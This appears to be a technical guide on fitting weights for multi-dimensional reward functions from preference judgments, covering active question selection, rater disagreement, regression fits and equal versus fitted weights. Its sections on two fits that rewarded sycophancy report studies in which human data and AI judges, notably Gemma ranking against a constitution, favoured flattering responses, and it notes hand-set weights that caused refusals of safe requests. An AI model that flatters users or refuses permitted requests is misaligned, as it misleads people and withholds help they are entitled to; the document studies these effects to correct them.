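A developer who collects judgments one at a time can use each answer to choose the next pair. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) construct "would you rather" questions from scratch so that each answer roughly halves the remaining region of possible weights.

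With two weights that sum to one, the person first decides whether to give up one unit of harm avoidance for one more unit of help. If they accept, the help weight is above 0.5, and the next question increases the loss to three units for the same gain, which tests whether the weight is above 0.75. Five answers narrow the weight to an interval about 0.03 wide. For n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n times the logarithm of the required precision.

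This method works only if people answer consistently. One wrong answer permanently discards the region that contains the true weights, and mistakes are likely because the method asks people to compare options that are nearly tied. If each answer is right 80% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 33%. The recorded answers never contradict each other, but only because the method never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one.

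Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, allow for mistakes by keeping a probability distribution over the weights. They start with a uniform distribution over non-negative weight vectors of length at most one. After each comparison, they use the Bradley–Terry model to make weights that fit the answer more probable, without ruling the others out. The next question is the pair for which even the less informative answer would remove the most probability. In symbols, they maximise

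min(E[1 − p], E[p])

where p is the probability that the person prefers the first option and E is the average over the current distribution of weights. Two identical options also reach the maximum of this expression, 0.5, since every set of weights predicts a coin flip. Anyone applying the criterion to text therefore has to exclude near-duplicates first.

The MORAL experiments used agents in small grid worlds. In one, an agent could help six people escape or spend time at a fire extinguisher. A program answered the questions and always put saving people first. After 10 questions, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher than it could have. After 25, it closely matched the stated priority. A method that learned the whole reward from comparisons needed 1,000 of them and did much worse on the fire task. That comparison favours MORAL because it also had demonstrations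 and a ready-made reward for the fire task.

In a larger grid world, choosing questions actively beat choosing them at random, and 50 random questions gave a slightly worse result than 25. The error rose sharply when the program answered 10% of questions at random. But even with 30% random answers, active selection remained slightly better than random selection with perfect answers. These results support the selection rule but don't show how many questions about language real people would need to answer.

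*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, using a form of binary search that allows for noisy answers. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) went further and tested small numbers of judgments with people. In their method, PReF, a neural network first learns shared reward features from many users' choices. For a new user, PReF fits only the weights on those features, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It asks the user to compare the pair of responses whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, given the information already collected.

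Twenty-eight volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 comparisons set each volunteer's weights, and in the other 15 the volunteer chose between a personalised response and GPT-4o's default one. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). In a separate experiment with simulated users, 15 actively chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

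PReF also did better than written instructions. Its responses won 76.7% of comparisons against unpersonalised ones after five answers and 80.2% after ten, compared with 61.9% for responses that used instructions PRISM participants had written for themselves. Language models supplied the judgments in this test, so it gives only modest support for fitting weights to choices rather than asking people to describe what they want.

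*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) also learns shared features and then fits each person's weights, which can't be negative and must sum to one. It uses data from PRISM participants and from workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| Data | Judgments per new person | Accuracy, one reward for everyone | Accuracy, LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

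The second row uses the larger of their two training sets. The gain there is small even though each person gave over ten times as many judgments. One possible reason is that people disagree less about summaries than about the subjects in PRISM.

Four judgments can be enough only because the features already describe how users tend to differ. Learning those features took judgments from hundreds of other people in PRISM. Dimensions such as helpfulness and honesty come from a developer's priorities, so they may describe those differences less well. A personal fit also has to match just one person's taste, while reward weights usually have to represent a group.

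Vu and colleagues choose both the pair to label and the dimension to label it on. They compared their method with random selection and with two methods that choose pairs without regard to the dimension, giving each 1,800 labels. With Qwen3.5-9B and two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, their method raised the average reward to 10.7, against 9.4 for random selection and 8.6 for each of the other two. With five objectives, all four averages were about 69.5 and differed by less than 0.2. An automatic oracle supplied the labels, and the method trains a policy directly instead of estimating weights, but the two-objective result suggests that active selection can do worse than random selection when it ignores the dimensions.

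For a first evaluation set, a fixed batch with varied switching points is easier to run and check than an adaptive one. Active selection becomes more useful when each judgment takes a lot of effort, such as an hour of an expert's time.

### Disagreement and who the raters are

Raters often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 76% agreement among annotators whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with each other, and 63% among Anthropic's. Li and colleagues had two people rate 130 of their pairs and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the raters chose each side equally often, this kappa would mean they agreed on about 58% of pairs.

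Low agreement is normal on conflict pairs, because the most informative ones are close calls. It becomes a problem when it hides lasting differences between raters. Suppose half the raters value help three times as much as harm avoidance, and the other half do the reverse. On a (+1, −1) pair the pooled votes split evenly, so equal weights fit the data although no rater holds that view. Showing some pairs to the same rater twice helps distinguish lasting differences from inconsistent answers. Raters who agree with their own earlier answers but not with each other weigh the dimensions differently.

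Reliable raters give more information per answer, but selecting raters for consistency can also change the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a reliability parameter, so that a developer can choose the pair and the rater together. On an evenly balanced pair, doubling that parameter quadruples the information from an answer. However, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. A developer who filters raters should report the weights with and without the filter.

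Several judgments about one prompt are not independent, because the raters react to the same topic and often to the same response. If m judgments share a prompt and their errors have correlation ρ, they count as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 50 prompts, four judgments each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 judgments count as about 105. The same applies to judgments from one person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's labels also shift with their state during a session. Presenting the pairs in random order at least stops tiredness from affecting one topic or dimension more than another.

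Instructions to annotators can determine the fitted weights in advance. Li and colleagues note that developers using human feedback commonly tell annotators to prefer safe outputs. If the guidelines say that safety comes first, weights fitted to the judgments reflect the guideline writer's priorities, plus noise from the raters. Instructions for a weight-setting study should define the dimensions without saying which matters more.

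The exception is a developer who wants raters to apply the company's own priorities. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, because raters extend the designers' judgment. In its evidence model, raters help establish facts, so their expertise matters. In its authority model, raters represent a wider public and have a right to influence the outcome. The evidence model suits judgments about whether a claim is true. The authority model seems to fit better when deciding how much usefulness people should give up for safety, but easily recruited crowdworkers have a weak claim to decide this for everyone. This is a good reason to use different raters for scoring honesty and for setting its weight.

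### Rare harms and claims that raters cannot check

Suppose raters look at 200 independent responses from ordinary use and find no severe harm. If the true rate of severe harm were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives q = 1.5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.5%. At that rate, a million responses would include 15,000 severe harms. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 responses with no severe harm found. If raters recognise only half of the severe harms they see, the bound from 200 responses doubles to about 3%.

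Such a set also contains no evidence about how much people would give up to avoid a severe harm. Applying a weight fitted on mildly risky answers to catastrophic ones means assuming that people would make the same trade-off for both. Adding dangerous prompts gives raters severe cases to judge, but the enlarged set can no longer be used to estimate how often those cases occur.

Honesty is hard to judge for a different reason. Raters often can't tell whether a confident claim is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked 475 crowdworkers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from real Gemini responses, using online research. Individual ratings matched high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes and 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine.

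Errors like these make raters seem to care less about honesty than they do. If people identify the more honest of two responses 75% of the time and get it backwards the other 25%, the average difference they perceive is half the real one (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5). The fitted weight on honesty would then be roughly half what it would be if they always judged correctly. This calculation is only illustrative, because the study tested single sentences. But its raters were looking specifically for errors, and people choosing the better answer overall may check less.

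The bias may be worse than this if false answers also sound better. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without new measurements, that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate one that admits uncertainty. If it is right, the honesty weight fitted to such pairs could even be negative. If the honesty reward model was trained on judgments from people with the same bias, its scores will agree with the raters' mistakes, so the human evaluation set won't reveal the problem.

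More judgments of the same sort won't correct this, because the errors all push the weight in the same direction. Raters need better information before they choose. Jain and colleagues found that showing people an AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing only search results and quoted evidence did not. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers used the AI's ratings for cases where it was confident and ratings from people shown this evidence for the rest. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the AI's verdicts made them less accurate, so a long labelling project has to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

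## Fitting the weights and checking their signs

Once people have judged the pairs, a logistic regression turns their choices into weights. This takes less than a second for a few hundred pairs. The weights need more careful interpretation, because a fitted weight sometimes has the wrong sign, as if raters preferred less of a quality that the developer wants more of.

### The basic fit

The procedure has four steps:

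1. For each pair, subtract B's score from A's on every dimension, with all scores on their fixed scale.
2. Record 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. A tie can count as half a choice for each.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the choices on the score differences, without an intercept. Its coefficients are the weights that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
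4. If all the coefficients are positive, divide them by their sum.

The regression has no intercept because two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. Raters may still have a habit unrelated to the scores, such as favouring whichever response appears first. To check for this, a developer can label the response shown first as A and refit the model with an intercept. An intercept of 0.2 would mean that raters pick the first of two responses with equal scores 55% of the time.

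Software defaults can change the result. Logistic regression in scikit-learn, a Python library, adds an intercept and penalises large coefficients by default. This penalty is a form of shrinkage and can be useful, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

### An example by hand

Suppose raters judge 200 pairs. In 100 of them, A is one unit more helpful than B and equal on harm, and raters choose A 73 times. In the other 100, A is one unit more helpful and one unit more harmful, and raters choose A 27 times.

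The logit of a proportion p is log(p/(1 − p)). It is the inverse of the logistic function, so it converts a choice rate back into a reward difference.

| Score differences (help, harm avoidance) | Times raters chose A | Logit | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 | 73 of 100 | +0.99 | w_help = 0.99 |
| +1, −1 | 27 of 100 | −0.99 | w_help − w_harm = −0.99 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a harm-avoidance weight of 1.99, so harm avoidance weighs about twice as much as help. Dividing both weights by their sum, 2.98, gives 0.33 for help and 0.67 for harm avoidance.

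The variance of each logit is about 1/(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), or 0.051. The standard error of the ratio between the weights is √(2 × 0.051)/0.99, or 0.32, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.6. These raters clearly care more about a unit of harm avoidance than about a unit of help, but 200 judgments are too few to estimate precisely how much more.

That formula treats the error in the ratio as symmetric. Fieller's method, a standard alternative for ratios, gives 1.5 to 3.0. Both intervals assume independent judgments. If groups of judgments share prompts, so that the 200 judgments are worth only about 105 independent ones, the simple interval widens to between 1.1 and 2.9.

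In this example, any curve that treats A and B symmetrically gives the same ratio as the logistic curve. One unit of harm turns a 73% preference for A into a 73% preference for B, so it must subtract twice the value of one unit of help. If the two percentages differed, the ratio would depend somewhat on the curve.

Two weights can match two choice rates exactly, so we can't use these data to test whether a weighted sum is the right form, but we can test it with a third kind of pair. If A is two units more helpful and one unit more harmful, the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts that raters choose A half the time. With 100 such pairs, sampling error could put the observed rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%. A rate of 20% would be evidence against the weighted sum, at least in these units.

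### What the size of the coefficients means

The sum of 2.98 reflects how consistently the raters chose. Suppose a more hurried group has the same priorities but chooses A 60 times in the first 100 pairs and 40 times in the second 100. The weights become 0.41 and 0.81, so their ratio is still two, but their sum is only 1.22.

Training with these raw coefficients would have the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by about 2.5, so the policy would stay closer to its starting model only because the raters were in a hurry. Dividing the coefficients by their sum prevents this.

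The original size of the coefficients is still worth recording because it indicates the quality of the data. Fieller's interval for the hurried group runs from about 1 to more than 70 because their choices barely rule out a help weight of zero. Small coefficients can also mean that the reward models score the responses badly, in which case more careful raters would not help much.

### Rankings, ratings and demonstrations

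If people rank several responses, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same method. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best response, sets it aside, then picks the best of the rest. At each step, the probability of picking response k is

exp(R_k) / Σ exp(R_j)

where the sum runs over the responses still available. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The developer finds the weights that make all the observed rankings most probable, then normalises them as before.

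Splitting a ranking of four responses into six pairs and treating them as independent judgments would overstate the evidence, because the ranking contains only three choices. Plackett–Luce avoids this, but it assumes that the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on which others are on the list. That assumption is doubtful if some of the responses are near-duplicates.

When people give each response an overall numerical score, ordinary least-squares regression can estimate the weights, as it did in PARADISE. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied it to 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had marked the answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria, but the dataset did not include how many points each criterion was worth. The fitted weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least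 98.5% of the variation in scores.

The assistants probably followed a marking scheme with whole-number points, which the regression recovered. People who compare chatbot responses have no such scheme, so a developer should not expect such a close fit.

A reward can also be fitted without asking anyone to compare responses. Wiliński and colleagues used logistic regression to distinguish expert demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from a language model's own responses. Their features included helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topic, along with their squares and products. On new data, the fitted score ranked a random demonstration above a random model response 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children.

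The score was much less useful for choosing between responses to the same prompt. The response it picked from 16 beat a random alternative in only 58% of decided comparisons. The team thinks the 16 responses were too similar. Another possible reason is that the features that separate expert writing from a model's output are of little use for predicting how people trade one quality for another.

Training results were mixed too. When training started from the original model, the fitted reward did no better than the equal-weight mean of helpfulness and harmlessness. When training started from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the fitted reward produced a model with a win rate of 85.8% against the original model, 12 points higher than with the equal-weight mean. The fitted reward also had extra features, and the team kept refitting it during training, so better weights may not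 explain the gain.

### Fitting weights to a written policy

A developer who already has a detailed policy can use its rules to rank responses. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A language model estimated the probability that simple statements about a response were true, for example that it contained a short apology or criticised the user. The model also estimated the probability of each of five overall classes, from ideal to containing disallowed content.

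This gave 20 features for requests the model should flatly refuse, 23 for requests it should decline with care, such as those about self-harm, and 18 for requests it should answer. The total reward added these features to the score from an existing helpfulness reward model:

R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is a feature and wᵢ its weight. The training data covered about 6,700 prompts, with four synthetic responses to each. The policy's rules determined the ranking, so the fitted weights reflect the policy and not anyone's reactions to the responses.

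Mu and colleagues fitted the weights by minimising the hinge loss. For each pair in which the policy ranks one response higher, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (R_better − R_worse))

With the hinge loss, a lead of 0.4 for the better response gives a loss of 0.6, and any lead of at least 1 gives no loss. This suits rankings from rules, because a rule always produces the same ranking. If some set of weights reproduces every ranking, logistic regression has no finite solution, since scaling up all those weights always makes the rankings more probable, but the hinge loss reaches zero at finite weights.

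Hinge loss suits human choices less well because it ignores the size of a majority. In the 200-pair example, it gives a ratio of two, like the logistic fit. If raters had instead chosen A 60 times in the first 100 pairs and only 5 times in the second 100, the logistic fit would give a ratio of about 8, but hinge loss would still give two. In both cases, hinge loss sets each majority's preferred response exactly one unit ahead.

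The overall size of the weights matters in OpenAI's method because the helpfulness score keeps a fixed weight of 1. Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with simple hand-set ones, which ranged from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. They also tried multiplying the hand-set weights by ten.

| Safety weights | Refusals in the ideal style | Combined safety and usefulness score |
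|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set, multiplied by ten | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Fitted | 76.7% | 94.1 |

The combined score rewards a model for avoiding unsafe content and for answering safe requests. Its standard errors are 0.8 to 0.9, so the three results are not clearly different. The hand-set weights led to less unsafe content but more refusals of safe requests. Refusal style changed more, and most of that change came from multiplying the same weights by ten. A developer who adds dimensions to an existing reward therefore has to choose the size of the new weights as well as their ratios.

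About 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights with few errors. This number is a poor guide to the size of a human evaluation set, because the rankings came from rules and so contained no disagreement between raters. Before training, the team counted how often the combined reward ranked another response above the ideal one on held-out data. A developer with human judgments can similarly count how often the weighted sum disagrees with human choices left out of the fit.

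### Narrowing down the admissible weights

Shi and Knox's method of successive questions finds a region of admissible weights instead of minimising a loss to get a single estimate. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so its length has no meaning.

Such a region helps a developer see which choices remain open, but the method cannot use the 200-pair example as it stands. Raters gave both answers to each kind of question, so only setting every weight to zero satisfies all the answers.

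Using only the majority verdicts avoids the contradiction but loses most of the information. The verdicts show only that help has a positive weight and that harm avoidance has a larger one, which could be 1.1 or 100 times as large. Further questions with different exchange rates would narrow the range. The method therefore seems better suited to one person who is responsible for a policy than to a crowd of raters. Shi and Knox present the method as theory, without experiments.

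Their method also keeps every weight at zero or above by default. If people preferred flattery, the weight on avoiding flattery could fall towards zero but never below it, and the developer could mistake this preference for indifference. An unconstrained logistic regression can show that people prefer the quality the developer wants to discourage.

### Two fits that rewarded sycophancy

Williams found in 2024 that human preference data rewarded sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. His method, multi-objective reinforcement learning from AI feedback (MORLAIF), trained a separate preference model for each principle. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the training data by judging which of two responses was better on that principle alone. Williams used human preferences only to fit the weights.

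Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight. Since a higher score meant less sycophancy, this implies that people preferred the more sycophantic response when the other scores were equal. Overlap with another principle probably doesn't explain this, because sycophancy correlated only weakly with the rest. Scoring errors are harder to rule out, because GPT-3.5-Turbo saw only the conversation and the two responses, and may have mistaken agreement with a user who was right for sycophancy.

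Williams reports that setting this weight to zero or making it positive slightly reduced performance. But he measured performance by agreement with the same kind of human preferences that had produced the negative weight, so a small drop would be likely even if the change made the model better.

He also compared the weighted sum with six other ways of combining the scores, including the minimum, the median and the geometric mean. The methods he tested on human preferences all predicted them about equally well. He then used each method to train GPT-2-medium, which was small even then, and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the results. The differences were indistinguishable from noise.

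The median uses no fitted weights, so this experiment gives little reason to think that fitting weights helped. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, which makes different methods more likely to agree on the better response. A test on conflict pairs might have shown a difference between the methods. The result is also weak evidence about current models, because it rests on a small model and an automatic judge.

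Gaebler and colleagues did a much larger fit in September 2026, with 89 rubric items and three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each model, they fit the weights to about 800 rankings using the Plackett–Luce method. The rankings came from the model they planned to train, not from people. The model read Claude's constitution, chose the response that best followed it, and repeated this with the remaining responses.

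The same model also scored the responses on the rubric items, so the fitted weights describe how it applied the constitution and are not evidence of what people prefer. Any misreading that affects both the scores and the rankings could also make the fit look better than it would with independent judges.

The rankings came from four settings, with 200 in each: feedback on a user's work, job recommendations, harmful requests and political questions. Each ranking covered two responses for job recommendations and nine for political questions, so political questions supplied about half of the 3,200 successive choices used in the fit. A weight on a general quality such as clarity could change if the mix of settings changed.

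Their measure of sycophancy was more careful than Williams's. When a user said they liked or disliked a poem, for example, the grader obtained a new response to the same request with that opinion removed. It then scored how far the original response had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. This distinguishes sycophancy from deserved praise.

A higher score on this item means more sycophancy, so a positive coefficient rewards it. The coefficient was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings favoured sycophantic responses even though the constitution discourages them. All three models had the same instructions, so including a principle in the constitution does not guarantee that an AI judge will weight it with the intended sign. But with 89 overlapping items, chance could also affect the sign of any one coefficient.

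To correct the reward, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted penalties for sycophancy and for the opposite fault, moving away from the user's opinion to appear independent. They used the new reward to choose the best of a fixed set of responses for each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. They also used this procedure to vary the weight on helpfulness.

The researchers then measured the gap between each model's ratings of the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. Larger penalties greatly reduced this gap in all three models, including on arguments, a type of text not used in training. Some of the gap remained, partly because errors in the sycophancy scores sometimes gave the more sycophantic response the higher reward.

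### Deciding what to do about a negative weight

Before changing a negative weight, a developer should find out why it is negative. Suppose that in 100 pairs, response A scores one unit higher than response B on honesty and the same on every other dimension, and raters choose A 45 times. The fitted weight is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so chance could easily explain the sign. If raters choose A only 30 times, the weight is −0.85, almost four standard errors below zero. The developer should then check that a higher score is meant to indicate more honesty, and read some of the pairs in case the reward model is measuring something else.

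If the raters really favour the wrong quality, one solution is to constrain the signs during the fit. Gaebler and colleagues refitted their weights, allowing no negative coefficients for desirable behaviour and no positive ones for undesirable behaviour. They left the two items for left-leaning and right-leaning political arguments unconstrained because neither has an obviously correct sign.

This changed the main results little. On harmful requests, the correlation between GPT-OSS's constrained reward and five existing reward models ranged from 0.37 to 0.50, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 before. The constraints therefore did not make the rankings less conventional, but agreement with existing reward models is only a rough check because those models may also have learned to favour sycophancy.

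Constraining one weight can also distort the others. Suppose a developer scores help, harm avoidance and candour, where candour means the absence of flattery. Raters judge 100 pairs of each of these kinds:

| Score differences (help, harm avoidance, candour) | Times raters chose A |
|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | 73 |
| 0, +1, 0 | 62 |
| 0, 0, +1 | 38 |

Without constraints, the weights are about 0.5 for help, 0.5 for harm avoidance and −0.5 for candour. If the candour weight cannot be negative, it becomes zero and the help weight rises to 1.0, so help counts twice as much as harm avoidance instead of equally. This happens because A is both more helpful and more flattering in the first row. With the candour weight at zero, the help weight has to account for all of A's popularity.

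A safer procedure is to fit the weights without constraints and then replace only the weight on candour. The raters' liking for flattery then does not affect the ratio between the weights on help and harm avoidance. This is closer to what Gaebler and colleagues did when they added a sycophancy penalty to the unconstrained reward. The resulting weights will predict the raters' choices less well than a constrained refit would, but this is acceptable because the aim is not to predict their liking for flattery.

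Setting the weight on candour to zero only stops the reward from directly favouring flattery. Training may still increase flattery if a related quality, such as warmth, has a positive weight. To discourage flattery, the developer has to give candour a positive weight, but cannot determine from the raters' choices how large it should be.

The main objection to such changes is that they replace a measurement with the developer's own choice. A company that overrides its raters whenever it dislikes the result cannot claim that the weights represent them. This is true of the weight that the developer changes. But the developer had already chosen the dimension's direction when they decided that candour was worth scoring, and they needed the judgments only to estimate how much candour is worth compared with other qualities. Raters may also fail to notice that they are being flattered, so their choices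 are weak evidence that they want flattery.

This defence is weaker for dimensions such as caution or detail, where more is not always better. A negative weight on caution may show that the responses are already too cautious, and a sign constraint would hide this. It makes sense to constrain only the dimensions whose direction the developer can defend without looking at the data, and to list them before the fit. Publishing both the original and the changed weights lets others see where the developer overruled the raters. Gaebler and colleagues point out that neither a constitution nor preference data can settle whose values a model should reflect.

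The choice of dimensions can sometimes limit a bias even without sign constraints. Gaebler and colleagues altered the preferences in their job-recommendation data to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up this bias, while those trained with rubric-based rewards picked up much less of it, with or without sign constraints. The rubric could record that a response treated people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefited, so a linear fit could not directly reward the stereotype.

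But that comparison favours the rubric. The researchers fitted its weights to 200 altered job pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other settings, while they fine-tuned the neural reward models only on job pairs with the altered preferences. Some of the rubric's resistance to the bias may have come from the extra data.

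## What a small sample does to fitted weights

With too few judgments, a fitted weight can have the wrong sign even when raters value the quality. Chance can also reverse the order of two weights or double the ratio between them. The 200-pair example gave a usable ratio because it had only two dimensions and pairs that isolated them. With more dimensions and ordinary pairs, 200 judgments give less precise estimates of the weights.

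### The size of the errors

Suppose a developer scores responses on three dimensions, and the score differences between paired responses are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on each dimension. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Inverting the average Fisher information over such pairs gives the standard errors of the fitted weights. The standard error of the smallest weight is about 2.27/√n, where n is the number of independent judgments.

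| Judgments | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, weight of 0.5 | Standard error, weight of 0.2 | Chance that the smallest weight comes out negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 800 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | under 1% |

The last column is based on normally distributed errors. With 200 judgments, the true value of 0.2 is 1.25 standard errors above zero, so the fitted weight will be negative about 11% of the time. A developer who drops every dimension with a negative weight would then drop one that people care about. Overestimates are just as likely. The fitted value will usually lie between −0.1 and 0.5, so the dimension could appear worthless or as important as the middle one.

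These figures assume independent judgments. If 200 judgments share prompts and carry only as much information as 105 independent ones, the chance that a fitted weight has the wrong sign rises from 11% to 18%.

Correlation between two dimensions increases the standard errors of their weights. If the correlation is ρ, the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.6, about 1.7 at 0.8 and 3.2 at 0.95. At 0.8, the developer needs 2.8 times as many judgments to get the same precision as with uncorrelated dimensions.

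The errors in the two weights also tend to cancel. When two scores nearly always move together, we can estimate the sum of their weights more precisely than the split between them. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is three times that of their sum. A fit might give 0.9 and −0.1 in one sample and 0.2 and 0.6 in the next, with the same total each time. Conflict pairs help estimate the split because the two scores move in opposite directions.

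### The case for equal weights

Psychologists faced this problem when they combined test scores to predict how students or patients would fare. Some concluded that it was usually better not to fit the weights at all. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) summarises Einhorn and Hogarth's 1975 argument that equal weights aren't estimated from the data, so outliers can't distort them, and that on new cases they often predict better than fitted weights and almost never much worse.

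Wainer argued that equal weights lose little even compared with the true weights. With independent standardised predictors, a coefficient that is wrong by e lowers the explained variance by e². Suppose each true coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and we replace them all with 0.5. Wainer put the expected loss for k predictors at k/96, but Laughlin pointed out in a 1978 comment on the paper that his integral leaves out a factor of two. The average of e² over that range is 0.25²/3, or 1/48, so the expected loss for three predictors is about 6% of the variance, not 3%.

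That is still a small loss, and Wainer concluded that unequal weights are rarely worth using when the aim is only to predict. Einhorn and Hogarth were more cautious and preferred fitted weights when a large sample gave clear evidence that the true weights differed.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collected comparisons on real data. The last two columns of this table give the correlation between prediction and outcome. The fitted weights were tested on cases outside the sample used to fit them.

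| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than fitted weights in the two comparisons with small samples and clearly worse in the one with a large sample. This fits Dawes's rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. For three weights, that would be 45 to 60 judgments. But the rule comes from regressions on numerical outcomes, and a choice between two responses carries less information than a number. The rule also doesn't account for how unequal the true weights are.

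Dawes explains the success of equal weights by a "flat maximum": weights close to the best ones produce almost the same output. In his example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. That may be close enough for predicting grades, but it is less reassuring for a reward, because two totals with a correlation of 0.80 order about 20% of pairs differently.

The argument also assumes that the predictors are not negatively correlated. Test scores usually meet this condition, since good students tend to do well on everything. Reward dimensions are often negatively correlated, because developers need weights where the qualities conflict. The two totals in Dawes's example order 12% of pairs differently if X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, and 30% if the correlation is −0.4, as it is between help and harm avoidance in the earlier example. In *Sensitivity of a Linear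 Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, Rozeboom (1979) raised the related concern that the demonstrations in favour of equal weights had used idealised sets of items.

Pruzek and Frederick replied to Wainer in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations. De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, reconcile this view with Wainer's by separating bias, which is how far a method is from the truth on average, from variance, which is how much its answer changes from sample to sample. Equal weights have no variance because they ignore the sample, but they are biased unless the true weights are equal. Fitted weights have almost no bias but a lot of variance when the sample is small.

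The two sides were describing different conditions. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) state that equal weights outperform fitted weights only when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences in importance. A developer can estimate when this happens.

### When fitted weights overtake equal ones

The calculation compares how many pairs each set of weights puts in the wrong order. Think of a set of weights as an arrow. A pair changes order when its score differences fall between the directions that two arrows favour. If the differences are independent and normal with equal spread, this happens for a share of pairs equal to the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. The angle θ between weights w and v comes from

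cos θ = (w·v) / (|w| |v|)

where |w| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If the true weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and the equal weights are 1, 1 and 1, the dot product of the two weight vectors is 1.7 and their lengths are 1.14 and 1.73. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.86, which makes the angle 30.2 degrees, so equal weights put 30.2/180, or 17%, of pairs in the wrong order.

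The angle for fitted weights depends on the sample:

1. The average of p(1 − p) over these pairs is 0.198. The fitted weights therefore have a standard error of 1/√(0.198n), or 2.25/√n, in each direction at right angles to the true weights.
2. Three weights have two such directions. The average length of an error made up of two independent normal parts is 1.25 times the standard error of each, which gives 2.81/√n.
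3. Dividing by the length of the true weights, 1.14, gives an average angle of 2.48/√n radians, or 142/√n degrees.
4. Setting 142/√n equal to 30.2 gives n = 22.

So fitted weights order responses better than equal weights from about 22 judgments on. If the true weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, the angle to equal weights is only 8.5 degrees. The average angle for fitted weights is then 116/√n degrees, so they need about 190 judgments to do better than equal weights.

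| Weights used | Pairs in the wrong order, true weights 1, 0.5, 0.2 | Pairs in the wrong order, true weights 1, 0.8, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Fitted to 50 judgments | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| Fitted to 200 judgments | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Fitted to 800 judgments | 2.8% | 2.3% |

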